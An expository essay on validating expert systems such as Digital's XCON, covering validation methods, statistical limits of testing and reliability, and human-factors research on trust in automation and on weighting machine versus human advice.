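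In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON, which by then contained a lot of duplication, and reduced it from 750 rules to 500. The rewrite took about four months of one person's time. By December the program had grown to 850 rules, and it later reached 2,500. To train people to support such systems, Digital eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

McDermott's group also developed XSEL for Digital's sales representatives. It prompted for the customer's needs, then chose a processor, memory, software, and devices such as printers. XCON then added the cabinets, controllers and cables to this outline. The sales representatives adopted XSEL much less than the plants adopted XCON.

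Accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, given how often XCON had been wrong when the plants adopted it. Technical editors configured orders all day, so XCON helped them by doing most of this work, even when they had to correct it. Sales representatives had customers to see, and using XSEL meant extra work at the start of a sale to prevent problems that mostly arose later, in the plant. Digital could also send every order through XCON, while representatives could write orders without using XSEL. XSEL also needed its own maintainers because XCON's had no time for a second system.

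### The methods collected in 1987

Robert O'Keefe, Osman Balci and Eric Smith published a catalogue of validation methods in 1987. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), the technical report behind it, describes most earlier validation as ad hoc, informal, and in some cases of dubious value. The table lists their main methods and what each would mean for XCON.

| Method | What the testers do | With XCON | Main weakness |
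|---|---|---|---|
| Face validation | Experts and users look at results and judge whether they seem right | The experts' review of 50 orders | Plausible mistakes get through, and the judges know the source |
| Predictive validation | Run past cases and compare the results with the known answers | Rerun old orders whose machines worked | The answer on file may be wrong, or one of several good ones |
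| Turing-type test | Experts rate answers from people and the system without knowing which is which | Mix XCON's diagrams with technical editors' | It takes many hours of experts' time and measures agreement with them |
| Field test | Users try the system in real work and report errors | Supervised use from January 1980 | Real users suffer the errors, and nobody counts the unnoticed ones |
| Testing of parts | Check modules, rules or data separately | Check the component descriptions | Sound parts may work badly together |
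| Sensitivity analysis | Vary an input or a weight and see how the output changes | Swap one component in an order | It can reveal odd behaviour without showing which answer is right |

The MYCIN team's blinded study was a Turing-type test, and varying MYCIN's certainty factors was a sensitivity analysis. Digital relied on face validation and a field test, which suited XCON's task because a technician could often see the errors.

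Testers also have to decide whether to look inside the program. *Methods of Validating Expert Systems* distinguishes between judging a system's decisions alone and also finding out why it made them. A system can be right for a bad reason, and its answers on the test cases won't show this. Reading all 2,500 rules is impractical, so O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest starting with those whose errors would do the most harm and those the program uses most often or least often. The rarely used rules are worth reading because routine use hardly tests them.

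The record used in predictive validation may depend on what an earlier expert decided, so the method may be less objective than it sounds. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a bank that predicts a company will do badly, withdraws its support, and a year later finds the company in trouble. The prediction came true partly because it led the bank to withdraw. Past experts also make mistakes. In tests of a personnel selection system, one of the two found that the earlier expert had missed or misread something in a number of cases where the system and the expert disagreed.

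A system that advises people also needs to be tested with the people who use it. In a trial of EDP-XPERT, an expert system that rated the controls in computerised accounting systems, auditors gave their own rating, saw the system's rating, and could then revise theirs. A significant number of the relatively junior auditors changed their answers, which shows that the system influenced them. Judging whether it improved their ratings requires a reference standard, and the only one in this trial was the judgement of other auditors.

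The choice of testers matters as much as the choice of method. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn against leaving validation to the programmers, who may be short of time and want the system to succeed. A sponsor can also want the system to succeed. McDermott writes that some people at Digital badly wanted to believe somebody could solve the configuration problem, and that those closest to XCON were willing to overlook its stumbles.

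### Rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one

A validation test can lead a company to reject a system that is good enough. O'Keefe and O'Leary, following earlier work by Balci and Sargent, call the probability of this error the builder's risk. The builder then spends more time on development or abandons the project. The test can also lead the company to accept a system that is not good enough, and the probability of that is the user's risk. The user then acts on bad advice, which in medicine harms a patient who usually had no part in the decision.

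With a fixed number of test cases, reducing the user's risk of accepting a bad system increases the builder's risk of having a good one rejected, so reducing both requires more cases. Suppose a 5% error rate is good enough, a 20% rate is not, and a company tests the system on 50 cases. If it allows up to five errors, it will reject a system with a 5% error rate about 4% of the time and accept one with a 20% rate about 5% of the time. If it allows only two errors, the user's risk falls to about 0.1%, but the builder's risk rises to 46%.

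The right balance between builder's risk and user's risk depends on how well the job is done without the system. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought that XCON could carry a high user's risk because the people who did the job before had performed rather poorly, whereas a medical system's user's risk must be close to zero. The supervisor at Digital was another reason to tolerate a high user's risk. But builder's risk can also harm users. If doctors at a clinic miss 30% of dengue cases, rejecting a program that misses 10% means more missed cases, though neither the builder nor the tester will see them.

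### Choosing cases that cover the task

If each of 420 components could be present or absent, there would be more than 10¹²⁶ possible orders. Most would make no sense as computers, but even the sensible ones would be too many to test. O'Keefe and O'Leary therefore advise testers to specify the range of inputs the system will receive, and then judge a test by how well its cases cover that range rather than by their number.

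Covering every kind of case can conflict with taking cases as they come. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a system that predicts bankruptcy, where about 4% of firms go bankrupt in a year. A program that predicted survival for every firm would be right about 96% of the time but useless. Testers need extra bankrupt firms to see whether a program can recognise them. But if half the test cases are bankrupt firms, the overall score no longer estimates how often the program will be right in use. The testers then have to report the results for the two groups separately or reweight them.

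Knauf, Gonzalez and Jantke (1999), in *Validating Rule-Based Systems*, offer a procedure for generating test cases. It identifies which inputs each output depends on, and the input values at which the output changes. A patient's temperature may have no bearing on a gastric ulcer. Where temperature does matter, the critical value may be 38°C, so 37.1°C and 37.2°C need not be tested separately. A system with ten inputs of ten values each has ten billion possible combinations, but if a conclusion depends on only three inputs, each with a single critical value, eight combinations cover it. The resulting sets are usually still too large for practical use, so the procedure cuts them further with criteria such as what matters to users, after which they can no longer be claimed to cover everything.

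They tried the first stage on a 71-rule program that identifies birds in Florida. They made 36 copies, each with one deliberate error, and treated the original as always right. The test cases exposed 26 of the errors. Simple changes to the procedure would have made nine of the other ten easy to catch. The last was an error of omission, which the method could not detect.

Although the missed omission was only one error in 36, it matters because the procedure treats two cases as equivalent when the available description of the task gives no reason to distinguish them. If a drug is dangerous in pregnancy and nobody has thought to record that, the procedure will not produce a separate test case for pregnant patients. XCON's early faults included many missing rules, and real orders exposed them because customers chose what to buy without knowing the rule base.

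### Experts who rate one another

To score the system's answers, Knauf and colleagues have several experts solve the same cases. The researchers then remove the names and shuffle all the answers together. Each expert rates every answer without being told that his own are among them. With four experts, one system and 20 cases, each expert rates 100 answers.

The method uses these ratings to judge the experts too. An expert's weight on a given case depends on whether he admitted that he couldn't solve it, whether he gave his own answer a bad mark, how certain he was of his ratings, and how the others rated his answer. Knauf, Philippow and colleagues (2000), in *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems*, give the formula for the system's score on one case, with all quantities between 0 and 1:

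score = Σ(competence × certainty × rating) / Σ(competence × certainty).

Suppose three experts are fully certain, and their competence on this case is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the first two give the system's answer a 1 and the third gives it a 0, the score is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. If the most competent expert gives the 0 instead and the other two give a 1, the score is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. A simple average would be 0.67 both times.

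The weighting is sensible when one expert knows a kind of case much better than the rest, and the others know that he does. It is less convincing when experts belong to rival schools. An expert whose colleagues all reject his answer loses weight, so his view of the system's answer also counts for less. If he is right, the panel's error counts twice against a system that agrees with him, once in the others' marks and once in the lower weight given to his. The method also treats an expert's bad mark for his own answer as a sign of incompetence, although he may have seen a better answer and recognised it.

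Knauf and colleagues then use the scores to repair the program. They rate each rule by the average score of the cases in which the program used it. If the experts preferred another answer in those cases, the procedure rewrites the rule to give that answer. The new program should do better on the same cases because the procedure used them to rewrite it, so only new cases can show whether it does better in general.

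### How much a clean record shows

Suppose XCON had made no mistakes at all in the 50 orders. If its true error rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of 50 correct orders in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 61%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set the chance equal to 5%:

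(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

A program that got one order in 17 wrong would therefore pass such a test one time in 20. The test rules out only error rates above 5.8%, and the true rate may be far lower.

With a larger number *n* of clean cases, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

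| Clean cases | Highest error rate compatible with them (95%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Digital's six experts settled into a pace of an hour per order, at which such a panel would need about 15 working years to review 30,000 orders. One error in 50 orders raises the bound on the error rate to 9.1%, and one error in a test meant to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 raises the number of cases needed from 30,000 to about 47,000.

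The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record in 50 orders is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 12%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are representative of future ones, that errors are independent, and that the system stays the same. XCON's history put these last three assumptions in doubt.

The 50 most recent orders in the autumn of 1979 were a fair sample of what customers wanted then. They became a poor guide to later orders because the average order had many more components by June 1980, and XCON began to handle a second computer, the VAX-11/750, that October.

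Orders can also be too similar to count as separate test cases. Some of Digital's customers bought many nearly identical systems. If 50 orders consisted of ten designs with five copies of each, a configuration that was right for one copy would be right for the other four, and the test would amount to ten cases. The bound for ten clean cases is 26%.

Rule changes affect all three assumptions. XCON compared every rule with every situation and preferred the more specific rule, so a new rule could take over from an old one in orders that the program had previously configured correctly. Suppose it had configured 3,000 orders without an error, and a programmer then added a rule that applied to 2% of orders. If the rule affects nothing else, the record still holds for the other 98%. For the 2%, the program's new behavior is untested, and in the worst case it gets them all wrong, which raises the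 bound from 0.1% to 2.1%. Errors from the new rule would also not be independent, since a faulty rule produces the same mistake in every order it applies to. Programmers often add rules because the products have changed, which is when past orders are least representative.

Between June and December 1980, XCON gained about 350 rules, or roughly two per working day, so no version lasted long enough to build much of a record. Rerunning old orders after each change would show whether the change had broken anything that used to work, but it would not provide evidence about orders nobody had tried. The 80,000 orders of 1986 are more than 30,000, but many different versions of XCON processed them and made plenty of errors.

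A program that improves with every correction is probably better than one with a long record at a constant 10% error rate, so Digital had reason to keep correcting XCON even if the changes made its error statistics harder to interpret. The evidence for an improving program has to come from the trend in its error rate, and that trend is little help in judging rare mistakes.

### When an error must almost never happen

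A mistake in configuring a computer wastes some time and perhaps a cable. For software that can crash an airliner, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same 3/*n* rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot establish such rates. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes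 in the same difficult places, and showing that the versions fail independently to that degree would take as much testing as showing the rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by considering how well a clean record predicts future performance. Suppose that, before testing, someone considers every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *n* clean cases, the probability that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is close to one half. After fifty clean orders, that person should therefore give roughly even odds on another fifty. To be much more confident, they would need to have had good reason to trust the program before the test began.

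Engineers may have such reasons, including a mathematical proof that part of the program meets its specification, a design simple enough to check by hand, or long experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this evidence has value, but not that it could support a figure as extreme as one in a billion. A proof is a form of verification, so it doesn't help when the specification is wrong, as it was with XCON's additions. Simulation can supply many rare and dangerous situations, but its results depend on how closely it matches reality.

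Another reply is to accept a higher error rate from the program and add an independent check. If XCON got one order in 100 wrong and the supervisor missed one in 100 of its mistakes, only one order in 10,000 would reach the technicians with a fault. About 300 orders configured without error would show the first rate. Showing the second would take about 300 faulty configurations, all caught by the supervisor, and XCON would need about 30,000 orders to produce that many. Digital could have avoided this by inserting deliberate errors, as Knauf and colleagues did with the bird program.

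Multiplying XCON's error rate by the rate at which the supervisor misses errors is correct only if the two are independent. An unusual order may make XCON more likely to err and the supervisor more likely to miss the error. The supervisor's attention may also depend on how often errors occur. In 1980, staff reported a problem with two orders in five, whereas at 98% accuracy a supervisor would check about 50 orders for each one that was wrong.

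## A simulated pasteurising plant: how trust rises, falls and recovers

Confidence in XCON took more than a year to spread through Digital, but nobody there measured it, so McDermott could report only his impression. Around 1990, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray began measuring trust in the laboratory. They had people run a simulated pasteurising plant whose automatic controls sometimes failed, and repeatedly asked them how much they trusted the controls.

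When an operator left a pump on automatic, the controller set the pump's rate without offering a recommendation to accept or reject. Only some of the results therefore apply to expert-system advice. People can watch either a controller or an adviser succeed and fail, and can compare its performance with their own. But rejecting a piece of advice affects one decision, whereas switching off a controller means taking over its work, so how much operators relied on the controllers is a poor guide to how often people follow advice.

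### Running the plant

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes one version of the plant. Operators pasteurised orange juice using a juice pump, a steam pump and a heater. They could run these automatically or by hand. They tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. The simulation included realistic heat transfer and time lags, so the effect of a change took a while to appear.

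Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, summarise Lee and Moray's first experiment, published in 1992. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. John Lee reports in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

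Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if the plant's output didn't suffer. Apart from that, trust changed little with experience. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust had some functional specificity, though less within a machine than between machines. A doctor who reacted the same way to the dengue program's mistakes with infants would also lose some trust in its sound advice on adults.

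Muir and Moray's operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, and Lee found the same pattern in a later experiment. Less monitoring is part of the benefit of automation, but an operator may take longer to notice a fault in a trusted controller as a result.

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with 12 male students and a new simulation of a milk plant, then ran a further version with engineering students. Operators who lost trust after a fault regained it when the machine ran without errors again. The faults reduced trust relatively little, whereas Lee and Moray reported sharp falls. None of these experiments compared the controller with a human assistant, so they cannot show whether people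 forgive human errors more readily than machine errors.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their participants' ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998) restate it in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, an Air Force report that Lee and Moray reviewed:

*T*(t) = 0.570 *T*(t−1) − 0.740 *F*(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) *F*(t−1) + 0.062 *P*(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) *P*(t−1).

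*T* is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and *t* is the trial number. *F* is the size of the fault, which is 0 for no fault and 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the pump missed its setting by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. *P* is the combined performance of the plant and its operator, as a percentage of the best possible. The general form in Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, adds a random term for everything else that affects trust.

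Suppose the plant has been running at 70% performance without faults. The equation then predicts that trust settles at about 8.0. Now a pump misses its setting by 30%, and performance falls to 60%. Trust in that trial is

(0.570 × 7.97) − (0.740 × 3) + (0.062 × 60) − (0.013 × 70) ≈ 5.1.

The table shows how trust changes after that if the pump works properly again in the next trial and performance returns to 70%, and how it changes if the fault and the lower performance continue.

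| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fault appears | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| One trial later | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Two trials later | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Three trials later | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Four trials later | 7.9 | 3.9 |

The fault accounts for 2.2 of the 2.8 points that trust loses at first, and the lower performance accounts for the other 0.6. Performance alone would have to fall by about 36 percentage points to reduce trust as much as the fault does. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that a fault reduces trust even when output does not fall.

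The plus sign in front of the previous trial's fault means that trust recovers faster after a fault, not that faults raise trust. With that term, only about 17% of the fault's effect carries over to the next trial, instead of 57%. After that, the remaining shortfall shrinks by 43% per trial. The equation therefore predicts that most of the lost trust returns after one good trial, although people often describe trust as quick to lose and slow to regain.

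The equation behaves oddly outside the conditions that produced it. At 100% performance it predicts a trust rating of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. Because *P* includes the operator's own work, rescuing the plant by hand also raises the predicted trust in the automation. Lee and Moray found that adding ratings and faults from earlier trials did not improve the fit, but their participants were inexperienced, and this might not be true of people who have used a system for years. Raeth and Reising adapted the equation to combat pilots by adding danger and a longer memory, but they tried it on an imagined mission and had no ratings from pilots to compare with its predictions.

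### Trust against self-confidence

In Lee's second experiment, operators also rated their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it did not. According to Lee's dissertation, a model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. A third experiment gave similar results with different faults. Some of the model's success may come from inertia, however. Gao and Lee note that the model also included the operator's previous use of automation, and people often repeat what they did in the last trial.

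A novice who rates her trust in the controller at 6 and her self-confidence at 4 is more likely to use it than an expert who rates them at 8 and 9, even though the expert trusts it more. Both may be making the right choice if they have judged themselves and the controller correctly. A novice who overrates her own skill will reject help she needs, and telling her how good the controller is may not change this. An expert may likewise stay with manual control after the automation has become better than she is. MYCIN's team thought most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, and that satisfaction could have kept them from using the program even if they trusted it.

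People deciding whether to take a program's advice need to do more than compare their overall trust in it with their overall self-confidence. If the doctor in the hundred dengue cases relied on that comparison, she would follow the program every time, but she could do better by recognising the kinds of patient she judges more accurately than it does.

Gao and Lee used an experiment with 24 people to test a later model. Operators spent nearly all of each four-minute trial in one mode, either automatic or manual. Gao and Lee explain this by proposing that operators switch modes only when the difference between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence passes a threshold.

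This could make the effect of a fault on reliance last longer than its effect on trust. Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 7, and she switches modes only when her trust and self-confidence differ by at least 1.5 points. She starts on automatic with her trust at 8.0. The one-trial fault in the table lowers it to 5.1, which is 1.9 below her self-confidence, so she switches to manual. Her trust then climbs back to 8.0, but that is only 1.0 above her self-confidence, so she stays on manual. A questionnaire would then show that her trust had fully recovered, even though she had stopped using the automatic controller.

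The operator's trust may not recover if she can't see what the controller would have done. Gao and Lee therefore distinguish automation whose performance is always visible from automation whose performance is visible only in use. An adviser is usually the first type while people keep consulting it, because they can see its answer even when they reject it. But the answer will restore their trust only if they later learn that it was right. A doctor who has stopped opening the dengue program, like an operator on manual control, gets no new evidence about how well it performs.

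In the same experiment, some operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. The first group's trust was better calibrated and responded faster to faults in the automation.

### Does trust begin with faith?

John Rempel and two colleagues proposed in 1985 that trust in close relationships develops in three stages. It starts with predictability, as one person finds that the other behaves consistently. The second stage is dependability, a judgement that the other person can be relied on. The last is faith that the other will also be reliable in situations they have not yet faced together.

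Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. To test this, she and Moray asked operators to rate the automation on all three qualities, and looked at which rating best predicted overall trust at different stages of experience. They found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe the expected order as though Muir and Moray had confirmed it, but *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, which proposed repeating the experiment, also says the results suggested the opposite.

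The reversed order is plausible. A new user has no record to judge by, so her trust may rest on a general expectation that such machines work. After watching the pump for many trials, she can rate its predictability with more confidence.

But later experiments have not found the reversed order either. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues trained undergraduates on a simulated plant and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication of Muir and Moray. In Jieun Lee's thesis, dependability was generally the best predictor from the beginning onward, in the milk plant and in a driving simulator. The article and the thesis share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence.

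The data therefore support neither order. Dependability seems most likely to matter throughout, but this is tentative because the groups were small and the three ratings overlap. An operator who calls a pump dependable will probably also call it predictable, so a few ratings can decide which quality best predicts overall trust. The analysis also can't show that one kind of trust grew out of another, because it shows only which rating goes with overall trust at a given time.

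### How people track an adviser's accuracy

Later experiments tested advice directly. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick which of two pictures they had seen before. In each of 40 trials, participants chose from memory, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they were right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

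As in the plant, failures changed trust more than successes did. The size of the change also depended on the participant's own answers. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong too, and marginally more when the participant had been right without help. A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. So people who catch an adviser's mistake may lose less trust in the adviser than people who follow the bad advice, although both have seen the same evidence of its quality.

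However, reacting more strongly to failures than to successes may not be a bias. Suppose someone estimates an adviser's accuracy from its record of 8 right answers out of 10. One more right answer raises the estimate from 80% to 9/11, or 82%. A wrong answer lowers it to 8/11, or 73%. The failure moves the estimate four times as far because successes have been four times as common as failures. In this case, a reaction to a failure would be excessive only if it were more than four times as strong as the reaction to a success.

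Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, tested a wider range of accuracies. Thirty participants, mostly students, inspected simulated drinking glasses. They could not see whether a glass was faulty, so they had only a warning light to help them decide whether to pass the glass or examine it. They then saw the glass's true condition and rated their trust in the light. After ten practice trials with a perfect light, each participant completed 30 trials with each of seven other lights, whose accuracies ranged from 30% to 90%.

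After one trial, trust did not differ significantly between the lights. By the fifth, the order of trust matched the order of accuracy, and by about the 25th, trust had stabilised. It rose for lights that were right more than 70% of the time and fell for less accurate ones. The people in this experiment were therefore quite good at telling advisers apart, but they got the correct answer after every trial, and the experimenters spread each light's errors evenly over every ten trials. Users of real advice often lack these advantages.

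Advice that is right less than 70% of the time can still be useful. If good and faulty glasses are equally common, and the light is equally reliable for both, a participant who always follows a 60% light is right 60% of the time. If she follows it in a random half of the trials and goes against it in the rest, she is right only 50% of the time, because the light is her only information. With a 30% light, she should always do the opposite of what it indicates, which would make her right 70% of the time. Yet participants relied less on lights they distrusted. When they rated their trust at 3 out of 7, they followed the light 82% of the time in the first five trials and 52% in the last five.

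The threshold may reflect participants' initial expectations. If they expected a light to be right about 70% of the time, better lights would raise their trust and worse ones would lower it. Practice with a perfect light could have raised that expectation, so people with different experience might have a different threshold. The 70% figure is also rough, because the lights' accuracy varied in steps of ten percentage points.

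Yang and colleagues cite a similar figure from a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation tends to improve people's performance when it is more than about 70% reliable and may harm it below that. Unlike the threshold for the warning lights, this one is for performance rather than trust. It also applies to people who could do the task themselves, for whom an adviser that is 60% reliable can easily be worse than none.

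### Fixed memory or a running count

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) compares an equation of Lee and Moray's type with a Bayesian model, in which trust depends on accumulated successes and failures. The Bayesian model predicted people's ratings more accurately, probably in part because it allows trust to stabilise as experience grows. In the simplest version of such a model, a failure after 8 right answers out of 10 lowers the estimate by 7 percentage points, but a failure after 80 out of 100 lowers it by less than one. In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault of a given size lowers trust by the same amount on the tenth trial as on the thousandth. The Bayesian model also keeps trust within the limits of its scale.

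The older form is still used, though. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) models how a supervisor's trust responds over time to an autonomous system's performance, and finds that a first-order model is a reasonable approximation. In such a model, trust moves towards a level set by performance, closing a fixed share of the remaining gap in each interval, much as it does after a fault in Lee and Moray's equation.

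The better kind of memory depends on whether the program changes. A running count suits a program that stays the same, because one unlucky error in a long record should not matter much. But suppose a program has been right in 80 cases out of 100, and its developers then release a version that is right only half the time. After 20 more cases, a user who keeps counting will have seen about 90 right answers out of 120 and will still expect 75% accuracy. A user with a short memory would notice the decline sooner, but would also lose trust too easily in a program that had not changed.

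## The same advice, labelled as human or machine

The experiments with the pasteurising plant did not compare its controllers with a human assistant, so they left open whether people judge a machine more harshly than a person. Researchers can test this by giving two groups identical advice and telling one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from a machine. The MYCIN team hid the source of the advice to keep such effects out of its results, whereas these tests try to measure them.

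Some experiments found algorithm aversion, others found algorithm appreciation, and several found that the label made no difference. Much of this conflict seems to come from differences in what participants believed about the particular person and machine.

### Grounds for trusting a human expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something she doesn't understand. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert (which covers degrees and licences), signs of bias or self-interest, and track records. Track records may be the most useful, because a layperson can often check a result she could not have worked out, such as whether a predicted eclipse happens.

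Goldman was warier of treating the number of people who agree as evidence. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever he said, true or false, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Agreement adds evidence only if the others have judged the matter at least partly for themselves.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experienced firefighters often meet both conditions, and stock pickers generally don't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel sure of an intuition whether or not these conditions are met. Professionals may also be skilled at some of their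 tasks and not at others, without knowing which.

Patients have two further reasons to trust a doctor. Doctors are accountable, and can lose their licence for serious mistakes. They also share much ordinary experience with their patients, which lets patients guess when a doctor might fail. A doctor is more likely to make mistakes when tired or working outside her specialty, but any doctor who can diagnose dengue will notice that the patient is an infant.

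A machine adviser can offer some of these grounds. Its track record can be much better documented than a doctor's, since testers can run it on thousands of old cases, while few patients know how often their doctor is right. But that record applies only to the version tested. Agreement between advisers is weak evidence if they are copies of one program or learned from the same data. A regulator can approve a program, but the program has no licence to lose, so accountability has to rest with its developer or the hospital. A program also lacks the shared experience. A dengue program may do well on hard cases and then make a mistake that no doctor would, and the patient cannot predict when.

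People who respond differently to the two labels are therefore not necessarily biased. Someone told only that advice came from "an algorithm" has to guess at nearly everything above, and different guesses justify different amounts of trust.

### How much weight people give to advice

Most of these experiments ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask for the answer again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the advice that the person moved:

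weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a woman guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and her adviser guesses 163. If she changes her answer to 152, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight she gives it is 0.45. If she changes her answer to 149, the weight is 0.30. The weight ranges from 0 if she ignores the advice to 1 if she adopts it fully.

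If the adviser is one other person who is as good at the task as she is, she should usually move her guess halfway toward the adviser's. If their errors are independent and about 20 pounds each, the average of their two guesses will typically be off by only about 14 pounds. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people usually move only 30–35% of the way, which makes their estimates less accurate. She should give an average of many people's guesses a weight much closer to 1, where 1 means adopting the advice outright.

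The measure is undefined when a person's first answer equals the advice, and it can become huge when the two are close, so researchers cap it. A high weight is good only when the advice is good. An average of 0.45 could mean that everybody moved 45% of the way to the advice, or that 45% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it.

### Experiments that favoured the machine

Logg and her two colleagues averaged earlier participants' answers to produce the advice, so they could truthfully describe the same number as either other people's estimate or an algorithm's output. The table gives the average weight of advice in five of their experiments.

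| Task | Participants | Labelled as an algorithm | Labelled as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict the chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone will rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess the weight again, with university participants | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Make a visual estimate, knowing how each adviser reached its answer | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

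People gave the algorithm's advice more weight every time. When another 52 people chose between an algorithm and another participant as their adviser, 39 picked the algorithm. The team asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result. On average, they expected advice from people to get 14 percentage points more weight than advice from the algorithm, but it got about 11 points less.

In the last experiment, participants knew that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm drew on 314 people. They should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the person's advice and nearly all the way towards the algorithm's. They fell short by 26 points with the person and by 66 with the algorithm. So they preferred the algorithm but still underused it, which shows algorithm appreciation does not imply over-reliance.

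Earlier research on expert systems had similar results. In a 1998 study by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, described by Logg and colleagues, people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from an expert system than when they thought it came from a person. *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) cites a study of legal decisions in which people agreed with an expert system's wrong advice 79% of the time, even though they also had an attorney's correct analysis. That rate of over-reliance is high, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the attorney and the program gave different advice. Participants may also have expected an attorney to argue for one side.

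Amiot and colleagues used a messaging service to ask 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions about wilderness survival. Half thought they were talking to a chatbot called COCCO and half to a researcher called Hugo, but an experimenter sent all the messages from one script. On about half the questions, COCCO or Hugo contradicted the participant's answer, whatever it was. Participants deferred to COCCO 64% of the time and to Hugo 31% of the time.

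One possible reason is that people justified their answers more to Hugo, sending him 75 such messages and COCCO only four. Perhaps people feel they owe a person an argument, and are more likely to keep an answer once they have argued for it. The assistants also differed in more than name, since COCCO replied in about 2 seconds, while Hugo took about 12 and made occasional typing errors. Because the assistant contradicted right answers as well as wrong ones, frequently giving way was not a sign of good judgement.

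### After the adviser makes a mistake

In nearly all of these experiments, participants had not seen the adviser fail. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied what happens once they have. Participants chose between two forecasters who made different forecasts, so the design did not hold the advice constant. In the first of five experiments, 361 people used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, as a percentile of their class. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Then everyone chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

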